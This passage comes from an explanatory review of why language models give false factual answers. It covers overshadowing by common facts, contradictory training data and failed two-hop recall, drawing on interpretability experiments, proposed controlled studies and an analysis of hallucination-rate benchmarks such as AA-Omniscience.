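*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) comes closer to showing a competition between answers. When given the first token of the right answer, models completed many answers that they had previously got wrong. The first token can narrow the options considerably, since few Swedish universities begin with "Lu". But models also continued a correct start more confidently than an incorrect one of the same type and prior probability, which suggests that they had stored something about the particular fact. Without the supplied token, they preferred their own wrong start. The error may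 therefore arise at the first token, where the model ranks "Upp" above "Lu" even though it could have completed the right answer.

### Reasoning about a single fact

Written reasoning helps with two-hop questions, but it is less obvious why it should help with questions that need only one fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights.

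They sampled up to 100 answers per question and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. This separates right answers that are unlikely from those that are almost unreachable. An answer with a probability of 10% will almost certainly appear in 100 samples, whereas one with a probability of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of appearing.

Reasoning raised pass@k in all three models on both sets of questions. The improvement was often larger with many samples than with one, and for Qwen3 32B pass@k nearly doubled in some cases. About 90% of the questions in one set needed only one fact, and the other set had simple questions such as who wrote a book. Reasoning did not clearly help more on the questions that needed several steps.

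Part of the improvement did not depend on what the model wrote. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra computation made a difference. Very long filler reduced the benefit.

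The facts in the reasoning helped too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named Jitari Malla without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from this reasoning, removed the one that gave the answer, and added the rest to the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model again named Birendra, but with filler of the same length it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, lists of recalled facts worked considerably better than filler. That overall result is more convincing than the Nepal example, where the list of nine kings also removed the need to count.

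Single-answer accuracy with ordinary reasoning averaged 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets. If those figures are comparable with the filler results, extra computation alone produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. The recalled facts made more difference when the model had many attempts.

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't otherwise recall, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. The models also became more consistent, so they weren't just trying a wider range of guesses. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that even models trained to reason recalled more facts when told to think step by step, although the instruction didn't improve their mathematics.

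These results are hard to explain if the facts were missing, but it is less clear from them why the models had failed to state those facts. Recalling facts about Wennmark, or the extra computation itself, might strengthen the association with Lund or weaken the one with Uppsala. To find out which, researchers would have to track the probabilities of both answers while the model reasons.

Reasoning can also mislead a model. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts Gemini recalled in its reasoning. On one set of questions, the final answer was right 41% of the time when all the recalled facts were true and 26% of the time when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of the difference, but even among attempts at the same question, those with false facts were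 right less often.

### What the training text contained

A model can't store a fact that its training text never contained. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) therefore traced models' errors back to text collections used for training. The paper calls an error type A if the text contained the correct fact, type B if the text contained the false statement or something that could be mistaken for it, and type C if it contained neither. An error can be both type A and type B.

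The results depended on the subject. When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the correct one was often in the text, which makes these type A errors. When models wrote programs that relied on software packages that don't exist, the package names were often in the text. This was true of 21 of the 29 names from Llama 3 70B (72%) and 28 of the 73 from OLMo (38%). Some were private files in someone's project or packages that had since been withdrawn, so the model had taken a real name out of context.

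The researchers also asked about famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Models that described such a meeting rarely had a document mentioning both people to draw on. If the text gave the people's dates of birth and death, the models could still have rejected the question by retrieving and comparing those dates.

A type A error shows that the fact was available during training, but the model may not have stored it. An error about a senator's university counted as type A if one Wikipedia article named the correct university, and a model may retain nothing usable from one article. Ravichander and colleagues describe type C errors as overgeneralisation, but they identify them only by the absence of relevant text, so the category also includes guesses about missing facts. Of the models whose errors they traced, only OLMo had public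 training data, so they searched similar collections for the others. They also didn't test whether removing a document would prevent an error.

Counting mentions doesn't settle the matter either. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how accurately 38 models recalled academic references on 24 topics. Accuracy followed the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P + \beta\log_{10}S + \gamma),$$

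where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ estimates how often the topic appears in training text, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula includes no competing answers, which seems to favour the missing-fact view. But if every topic faced about the same number of competing statements, a rarer topic would also be at a greater relative disadvantage. The same curve could then result from competition.

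### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would control how often the fact and competing associations appear in training, and test the model with both probe and open questions. TrapQA uses probe questions but has no training counts or open answers. HALoGEN has open answers and searches the training text, but doesn't probe what the model stored.

Researchers could invent several thousand chemists and add them to the ordinary text used to train a model from scratch. Some chemists would have one statement about their university, others ten or a hundred, and a control group none. The researchers would separately vary how many other chemists with similar biographies went to Uppsala. They would then ask each question in open-ended form, with and without reasoning, and probe each fact repeatedly in several wordings. The explanations predict different results for a chemist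 who went to Lund as the number of statements about Uppsala grows.

| Explanation | Probe questions about Lund | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | No better than for the control group | No better than for the control group |
| The fact is stored but Uppsala overrides it | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls |
| The statements about Uppsala prevented storage | Accuracy falls towards the control group | Accuracy falls towards the control group |
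| The fact is stored but hard to retrieve, with or without a rival | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy is low from the start |

The probes would have to mention Uppsala as often as Lund, so that a model couldn't do well by agreeing with whatever university the question named. The open questions would show which wrong answers the model produces without being given options. Reasoning should help most in the second and fourth cases, where the fact is in the weights. The number of statements about each chemist also matters, because a model might fail to learn a fact that appears once in training and store one that appears ten times, yet still answer "Uppsala" when asked about either.

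## Do the four kinds of error share one mechanism inside the model?

Further questions can show that a model has stored a fact it failed to state, but not what happened inside the network when it answered wrongly. Researchers can study that directly in an open network, where they can record and alter every computation. If missing facts, overshadowing, contradictory training data and failed two-hop questions all involve the same components, they may be versions of one fault, in which a stronger association overrides a weaker one. Otherwise, they may be separate faults that produce similar wrong answers.

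### Reading and changing a network's activity

At every position in a text, a network holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds to it. Normally only the state after the last layer is converted into a prediction. The logit lens converts the state after an earlier layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. After "Tora Wennmark studied at", it might rank "Uppsala" first at layer 20 and "Lund" first at layer 40. It is less reliable in early layers, where the state doesn't yet resemble an output. Patchscopes can recover more information from those layers by copying a hidden state into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents.

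A hidden state represents many things at once. Researchers separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a state $x$ as a sum of a few active features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the fixed direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is its activation, which is zero for most features in any given text. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it.

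These methods only observe the network. A feature that is active whenever a model errs might cause the error, result from it or just accompany it. To test for a cause, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they replace a component's activity with its activity on another prompt. In steering, they add a feature's direction to the hidden state at a chosen strength.

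Even then, changing the answer doesn't prove that the component caused the original error. A strong enough signal for "Lund" just before the output would make a model answer Lund even if it had never read about Wennmark.

### Known names and the default refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate names a model can answer questions about from names it can't. They asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model answered at least two questions about it correctly, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the two-billion-parameter model, the best features separated the two groups on all four subjects, most clearly from about layer 9 of 26. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

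The researchers then steered the chat version of the model. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown things, as well as one about a famous basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, it declined far less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also very strong, with an added signal about twice as large as the hidden state.

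The same feature affects retrieval. The late attention heads that retrieve facts about a person attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name feature to a known name made these heads attend less to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a fuller version of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. In the chat format, it responded that it could find no record of him.

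They propose that the chatbot declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active for any user's question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers. Activating the features for known people and known answers on the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting them on the question about Jordan sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical".

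This arrangement can fail when a model has learned about a person but not the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write. It declined to answer when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Some of the known-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer that question too. A model trained on a lot of text about Wennmark's research but none about her education could fail in the same way.

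Default refusal explains why a model guesses, but not which guess it makes. Haiku presumably chose that paper because the paper and Karpathy are both strongly associated with deep learning. So a common association may have caused the error even in this case, where the model apparently lacked the right answer.

Some of the interventions on Haiku had unexpected results. Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the notable effects required pushing features far above their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

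*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for individual neurons that respond to a particular person or thing and found candidates in the early layers of seven models. The evidence that these neurons affect recall was clear only in Qwen2.5 7B.

### Overshadowing during training

Studies of known names examine models that are already trained. To see how overshadowing develops, *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* trained four Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on statements made of random tokens. Its method, PhantomCircuit, tracks both the errors and the connections involved. Each statement had four shared tokens, one distinguishing token and a one-token answer. The models went through the same data many times, and after each pass the researchers measured how often the models gave the common answer when the rare one was right.

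In many of the runs, this rate rose to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. The researchers attribute this to a shift in which statements contribute most of the loss. If there are five common statements for every rare one and all six start with the same loss, the rare statement contributes 17% of the total, so training mostly improves the common ones. Once the loss on each common statement has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, the rare statement contributes 67%, and training begins to correct the error on it.

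So at the peak, the model may not have learned the rare fact yet, which would make overshadowing similar to the missing-fact explanation. The model recovered only after repeated passes over the same exceptions, so a chatbot that encountered Wennmark's university once in pretraining might never recover.

Larger models reached the peak sooner but also recovered sooner, so how two models rank could depend on when training stopped. Higher relative popularity also brought an earlier peak and a faster recovery, but the recovery was faster partly because the design left the models far fewer rare facts to memorise. With 2.6 million tokens and six tokens per statement, there is room for about 72,000 rare facts at a ratio of 5:1 but only about 4,300 at 100:1.

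The error rate varied with attention to the distinguishing token. That token was one of five in the prompt, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give it a weight of 0.2. Heads that gave it more than 0.2 appeared as the error rate fell, and some disappeared as the error rate rose. In one example, the logit lens showed the common answer ahead until layer 5, where one of these heads passed information to the feed-forward layer and the rare answer overtook the common one. This evidence is correlational, since a head might attend to the token because the model has already learned the fact.

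The researchers also tested an intervention on a 410-million-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on invented facts. They selected prompts for which the model still gave the common answer, then removed connections that did little to distinguish the rare case. The smaller network gave the right answer, which suggests that the model had stored the fact and the removed connections were overriding it. However, the method searches for the best number of connections to keep for each prompt, and the researchers leave a full evaluation to later work.

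Attention to names also changed when models learned new facts in fine-tuning. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* measured this attention as a model began its answer. It found that the resulting errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, which is another parallel with overshadowing.

### Contradictions in the last layers

If training text contradicts itself about Wennmark, attention to her name isn't enough to select one university, because both are associated with it. To find where the conflict arises, Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to measure uncertainty after every layer in their two copies of GPT-2 XL, one trained with contradictory biographies and one without. Both copies became steadily more certain until about layer 40 of 48. After that, uncertainty kept falling towards zero in the copy trained without contradictions, but rose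 towards one in the other. If the unit is bits, one is the uncertainty of an even choice between two answers. Qwen3 4B, OPT 2.7B and Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern in their last layers.

The late split may not be specific to contradictions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where a model writes a word that its instructions forbid, and also found that failures and successes diverged in late layers. Many kinds of word choice may first become visible to the logit lens in the last layers.

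Pham and colleagues therefore also intervened, transferring the activity of attention layers from the copy without contradictions into the other copy. They then counted how often the answer changed to the version that both copies had learned. They also tried JUICE, a method that amplifies the activity of selected attention heads. They chose the 30 heads that contributed most to the answer they wanted and multiplied their activity by five. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

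| Model | Best single layer, invented people | Best single layer, real entities | Amplified heads, invented people | Amplified heads, real entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 | 14.1 | 96.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9 | 42.5 | 91.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5 | 30.3 | 99.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6 | 27.4 | 83.9 | 48.3 |

The real entities came from DYNAMICQA, the collection of stable, changing and disputed facts, and the researchers added false versions to the training text. Even so, both interventions worked much less well than they had on invented people. The models had already seen the real entities an uncontrolled number of times in pretraining, and fewer of the models' heads supported only one of the two answers. Experiments on invented people may therefore make contradictions look simpler than they are in a deployed chatbot.

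The high figures for amplified heads are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers selected those heads for promoting the desired answer. The results show that such heads can determine the output, but not that the model gave the other version because these heads were too weak.

Pham and colleagues also looked for attention heads that resolve contradictions in general. Between 5 and 27 heads per model ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. Patching only these heads changed 5% to 52% of the answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of those about real entities. The researchers conclude that there is probably no universal circuit for resolving contradictions. They think it more likely that separate components retrieve each version and the stronger signal determines the answer. However, they intervened only on attention, so they could have missed a shared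 mechanism in the feed-forward layers.

### Bridge entities that arrive too late

In a two-hop question, the right answer may have no signal until the model has found the bridge entity, which is John Lennon in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes to find out when this happens in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They looked for Lennon in the hidden state at "Imagine" and for the answer, Yoko Ono, in the hidden state at the last word. They excluded such questions if a model could answer them without the song or the word "performer", because the model might have used a shortcut.

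The bridge entity usually appeared in early layers and the final answer in later ones. Biran and colleagues suspected that failures occur when the bridge entity appears too late, after the layers that store the second fact. Their layer averages give this hypothesis only mixed support. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, Patchscopes first detected the bridge entity at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The difference was much smaller in Llama 2 7B, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

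A stronger test, called back-patching, copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the model can use its early layers again. Depending on the model and the position in the question, this corrected 32% to 66% of the answers that models had got wrong despite knowing both facts. However, a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Where a question has few plausible answers, some pairs might produce the right one by luck. The percentages therefore measure how many answers back-patching could correct with the best choice of layers for each question, not how many errors occurred because the model identified the bridge entity too late.

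Other interventions confirm that models can use a bridge entity. Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that replacing the representation of an intermediate item changed a looped network's later steps on ten-step questions. When the replacement came from another chain that had reached the same item, the answer stayed the same more than 99% of the time.

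In GPT-2 Large, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) found 54 attention heads with a notable effect on two-hop questions. Fourteen mainly affected the bridge entity (median layer 23) and nine mainly affected the answer (median layer 31), so the two steps occur in sequence. The other 31 heads affected both, so the steps also share many of the same heads. The small eight-layer network that Zhang and colleagues trained on two-hop questions also showed strong evidence of the bridge entity by layer 5, before it began the second step.

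This order doesn't always hold for longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to two- to four-step questions that GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. In Llama 3, on two-step questions, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

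Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of a question activates likely answers before the model has worked through the steps. When they corrupted the activity in early layers, GPT-J's answers depended more on the last words of the question, while Llama 3's depended more on the subject's name. In failures where a model knew every separate fact, the right answer was weaker in the early layers and often failed to dominate in the later ones. An early answer prompted by wording resembles overgeneralisation, though here they saw it in questions that the models got right.

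Timing also can't explain every failure. Balesni and colleagues stored facts in the right order across Llama 3's layers, and the model still couldn't combine them.

### One process or several

The evidence for each error comes from different models and different interventions.

| Error | Where the difference appears | Intervention that changed answers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess about a missing fact | Features for known and unknown names, clearest from layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B | Steering those features | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
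| Overshadowing | Attention to the distinguishing word, especially early in training | Removing connections, in selected examples | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B |
| Contradictory training data | From layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 XL | Patching or amplifying attention heads | GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT 2.7B, Qwen3 4B |
| Failed two-hop question | Between finding the bridge entity and retrieving the second fact | Back-patching | Llama 2 and 3, 7B to 70B; Pythia 6.9B and 12B |

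The layer depths at which different studies find these errors aren't directly comparable. A sparse autoencoder can detect that a name is familiar long before the output word is determined, while the logit lens detects a conflict only once it affects the prediction of that word. The same error could therefore appear in an early layer in one study and a late layer in another.

Attention to names is the best candidate for a shared mechanism. It is weaker for unknown names and during overshadowing, and in both cases the model relies more on the rest of the question. Pham and colleagues' account of contradictions also describes signals of different strength competing for the output. One could extend this account to all four errors by treating the signal for Lund as absent when the fact is missing, weak in overshadowing, matched by a competing signal when sources conflict, and late in a two-hop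 question.

But that description would fit almost any error, because when a model's most probable answer is wrong, it is by definition more probable than the right one. The idea of competition is useful only if it predicts what happens when researchers weaken the winning answer. If the right answer then emerges, it was already present but weaker. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features behind Haiku's guess about Karpathy, the model declined to answer, so the guess had been competing with a refusal. If the model never used Lund to look up the year in Wennmark's two-hop question, weakening "1477" wouldn't produce "1666" either.

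Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence for several mechanisms in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They sorted the features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 groups and labelled each by its apparent function. A group labelled as identifying countries was more active in false answers than in true ones on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, but more active in true answers on NQ-Open, a set of plain factual questions. They interpret the TruthfulQA errors as too little checking of what the model retrieves, and the NQ-Open errors as poor coordination between the parts that retrieve facts.

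Strengthening some groups and weakening others improved accuracy on both sets in the 2B and 9B models, so these groups affect the answers. But the contrast between the sets is correlational and may partly reflect the questions' topics. Neither set isolates one of the four explanations. NQ-Open, for example, could include both missing and overshadowed facts.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that the neurons that predict hallucination differ between subjects such as law, science and programming. Each subject may have its own kind of failure, or the same failure may affect facts stored in different places. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different-looking circuits for inputs of different frequency in a simple copying task, even though a shared core of components performed most of the copying. Lists of components that barely overlap are therefore poor evidence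 of separate mechanisms.

The four errors probably share a final stage, in which the model adds up the signals for each answer and outputs the one with the strongest total, but differ in what goes wrong before it. The evidence is strongest for the difference between missing facts and failed two-hop questions. Steering a familiarity feature can turn a refusal into a guess, while back-patching can recover the answer to a two-hop question from facts the model already has. Overshadowing is harder to classify, because the model may at first fail to learn the rare fact and later learn it but fail to use it.

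### Testing all four errors in one model

To settle the question, researchers would have to produce all four errors in the same model and apply the same interventions to each. They could train it on ordinary text plus biographies of several thousand invented chemists, then teach it to answer questions and to abstain. The chemists would fall into four groups:

- The text never gives the chemist's university.
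- It gives the university once, but most chemists from the same country went to a different one.
- It gives two universities, each in the same number of biographies.
- It names the chemist's supervisor and, in separate documents, the supervisor's university. The test question asks where the supervisor studied, without giving a name.

Only the second group should come from a country where one university dominates, because overshadowing could otherwise affect all four groups. All the questions ask for a university, so differences in the form of the answer wouldn't affect the comparison. For the fourth group, the researchers would keep only chemists for whom the model could answer both probe questions.

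They would then use half of each group to find the components that most affect its errors, and test those components on the other half and on the other three groups. This compares what the components do, which avoids the problem of circuits that look different but work alike. The researchers would also have to test the components on questions the model answers correctly, because some attention heads are probably necessary for recalling any fact and would affect all four errors without causing any of them. The first group has no right answer to recover, so for that group they would measure how often the model abstains and how its guesses change.

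If the errors have separate causes, increasing attention to the chemist's name should reduce overshadowing errors but not errors caused by missing facts. When the biographies conflict, suppressing the attention heads that support one university should lead the model to name the other. Back-patching should help mainly with the supervisor questions. If back-patching corrected overshadowing errors just as often, and increasing attention to the name also corrected answers to the supervisor questions, the case for a single mechanism would be much stronger.

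## Do larger and newer models make fewer of these errors?

Most experiments that separate the causes of false answers used networks far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and their findings on size seem to conflict. The overshadowing law predicts that larger models will replace rare facts with common ones more often. But Krestnikov's larger networks favoured correct solutions over random errors more strongly, and in Allen-Zhu's two-hop test only the largest transformers did better than guessing.

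### Why the size trends differ

The studies measured different things, in models of different sizes, on different data.

| Study | Score | Parameters | Training data | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Common answer given where the rare one is right | 160M to 13B | Random tokens, no false statements | Rises overall, but little within the Pythia family |
| Krestnikov | Right solution's share of the probability | 3.5M to 86M | Half correct solutions, half random errors | Rises from 19% to 59% |
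| Krestnikov | Right solution's advantage over a false one | 3.5M to 3.08B | Half correct solutions, half following a false rule | No advantage at any size, for the main rules |
| Lin and colleagues | Truthful answers about popular misconceptions | Up to 175B | Mostly web text | Generally falls |
| Allen-Zhu | Two-hop questions with the facts in the prompt | 1.3B to 8B | Web text | Near chance, except about 50% for 8B transformers |
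| Jung and Gonen | Invented terms explained as if real | 8B and 70B (Llama) | Undisclosed | Rises from 26% to 51% |

A model can become both more accurate and more prone to overshadowing, because the overshadowing score counts only one kind of wrong answer. Suppose two models answer 100 questions about Swedish chemists who studied at Lund. The smaller one answers Lund 10 times, Uppsala 40 times and something else 50 times. The larger one has learned more of the exceptions and has also learned the general pattern more strongly, so it answers Lund 30 times, Uppsala 60 times and something else 10 times. Its accuracy is three times as high, but the hallucination rate that Zhang and colleagues use is also higher, at 60% instead of 40%. If both models answer Uppsala 90% of the time when that is right, the relative rate $R$ rises from 0.44 to 0.67.

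The effect of model size also depends on how long the models are trained. In the random-token experiments of *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, larger models began to overgeneralise sooner and also stopped sooner. A large model would therefore overgeneralise more than a small one early in training and less later on. Commercial models see most rare facts only a few times, so it is unclear which stage of those experiments they resemble.

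The remaining differences mostly come from the data. A larger network usually predicts its training text better, which reduces errors only if the text makes the truth easier to predict than the falsehood. It did for Krestnikov's random errors, but not for false rules or popular misconceptions. By the same reasoning, a larger model should be better at retaining the one obituary that gives Wennmark's university as Lund, but also at reproducing the dictionary's error if many websites have copied it.

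These trends may not hold for the largest commercial models. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, cites Elon Musk's statement that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, which would be about 230 times as many as the largest model used to establish the overshadowing law. Grok 4 was the most accurate model on the company's test of factual knowledge in November 2025, and the company suggests that the model's size may be the reason. But developers change the training data and post-training along with the size, so comparing commercial models can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

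### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience*, to measure both what models can recall and whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. The original version had 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote them from academic and industry sources, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience* page.

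Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 private questions. Each model gets one attempt at each question, without tools, and has to write the answer instead of choosing from a list (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

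The Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the *remaining* questions on which it gives a wrong answer:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't change it. Kalai and colleagues' proposed grading rule gives the same score when the confidence threshold is 0.5, so a model that doesn't know Wennmark's university still does best by answering Uppsala.

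The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes right answers. A model that answers 99% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly at the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%. The table therefore also gives wrong answers as a share of all questions. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the leaderboard, and those for the other three models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked with ≈ are calculated from the published ones.

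| Model (reasoning effort) | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈12% | ≈9% | ≈57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | ≈5% | ≈37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65% | ≈17% | ≈17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | ≈2% | ≈50% | 4% | 46 |

Because of rounding, Fable's hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. That is higher than the 50% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable still gave fewer wrong answers overall than Opus 5.5 because it answered more questions correctly. But of the remaining questions, it answered a larger share wrongly instead of leaving them unanswered.

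Newer models do better on this test. In November 2025 the leading models gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones, so the best net scores were only slightly above zero. Fable gives more than six right answers for every wrong one, on a version that leaves out the easiest old questions. Familiarity with published questions doesn't seem to explain such scores. At the launch of version 1.1, the company compared 86 models on public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points.

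### The 4.2% figure

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions but does not state the level of reasoning effort. The figure matches the leaderboard's 4% at medium effort, but the company's launch article reports 11% at high effort.

The 4.2% is also a share of the questions that Carbon didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. If its accuracy at medium effort was close to the 58% it reached at high effort, it gave wrong answers to just under 2% of all the questions. Voss compares the 4.2% with rates of 3.3% to 7% for other models on Vectara's leaderboard, but those rates measure whether a model is faithful to a text it's given to summarise, so the comparison can't show whether Carbon recalls facts better than those models.

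Carbon's hallucination rate nearly tripled at the higher effort level, so the rate can't depend only on what a model has learned. Longer reasoning may have led Carbon to attempt questions it would otherwise have declined. That would fit the finding of Gekhman and colleagues that reasoning helps models reach more correct answers but also produces false intermediate facts.

The choice of questions also affects the measured hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% on the old version of the question set. On version 1.1, its accuracy was almost the same, at 48%, but its hallucination rate was 4%. Argon gave wrong answers to about 7.5% of the old questions and 2% of the new ones. When wrong answers are that rare, a few ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key can account for many of them. The hallucination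 rate of GPT-6 Astra, which guesses much more, fell only from 51% to 50%.

### Equal knowledge, different hallucination rates

Suppose two models can reliably answer the same 600 of 1,000 questions, and a guess at any of the other 400 has a 25% chance of being right. One model guesses at 300 of them and the other at 40.

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it knows | 600 | 600 |
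| Lucky guesses | 75 | 10 |
| Wrong guesses | 225 | 30 |
| Abstentions | 100 | 360 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 8% |
| Net score | 45 | 58 |

The cautious model's hallucination rate is about a ninth of the bold model's, and its net score is 13 points higher, but it has no factual knowledge that the bold model lacks. It looks less knowledgeable because its accuracy is lower, but accuracy includes the bold model's lucky guesses.

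Google's models may have changed in this way. On the old version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, which implies that it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of about 49%. Its successor, Argon, had a hallucination rate of 15%, but its accuracy was five points lower. Argon gave a right or wrong answer to about 58% of the questions, compared with about 77% for its predecessor. If both models stored the same facts, then Argon only withheld guesses, about a quarter of which would have been right. Argon could also have lost some facts and gained others, and the totals aren't enough to rule that out.

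The change is still an improvement for users, who see about a third as many false answers. But it is not evidence that Argon stores rare facts more reliably, or that common facts override them less often.

Very small models show even more clearly that a low hallucination rate doesn't require knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would score 0%. A plot of hallucination rate against size would therefore reflect both how many facts a model can hold and its developers' choices about when it should abstain.

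Those choices can change within a year. In November 2025, Anthropic led on net score because its models had the lowest hallucination rates. By October 2026, Google had the two lowest rates among the models at the top of the rankings, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right. Changes in abstention don't explain higher accuracy as easily. To reach 79% without knowing most of the answers, Fable would have had to guess correctly very often, which is hard when the questions aren't multiple choice.

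### What the wrong answers have in common

Fable's 12% corresponds to about 360 wrong answers. Some may be guesses about facts missing from its training text. In others, a common fact may have displaced a rarer one (overshadowing), or the model may have repeated a false version from the web. The published scores combine all of these errors, so a new model could make half as many errors from missing facts and twice as many from overshadowing without any change in its overall hallucination rate.

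The test's design also makes it hard to work out what caused the errors. Each model answers each question once, so nobody can tell whether it would repeat the same wrong answer, as it might if a strong association were responsible, or give a different one each time. The test has no probe questions to show whether the model stored the needed facts. Outsiders can't compare the wrong answers with the training text, because the questions are private and most developers don't disclose their data. Keeping the questions private is sensible for a public ranking because it prevents developers from training on them, but it means that only Artificial Analysis can sort the errors.

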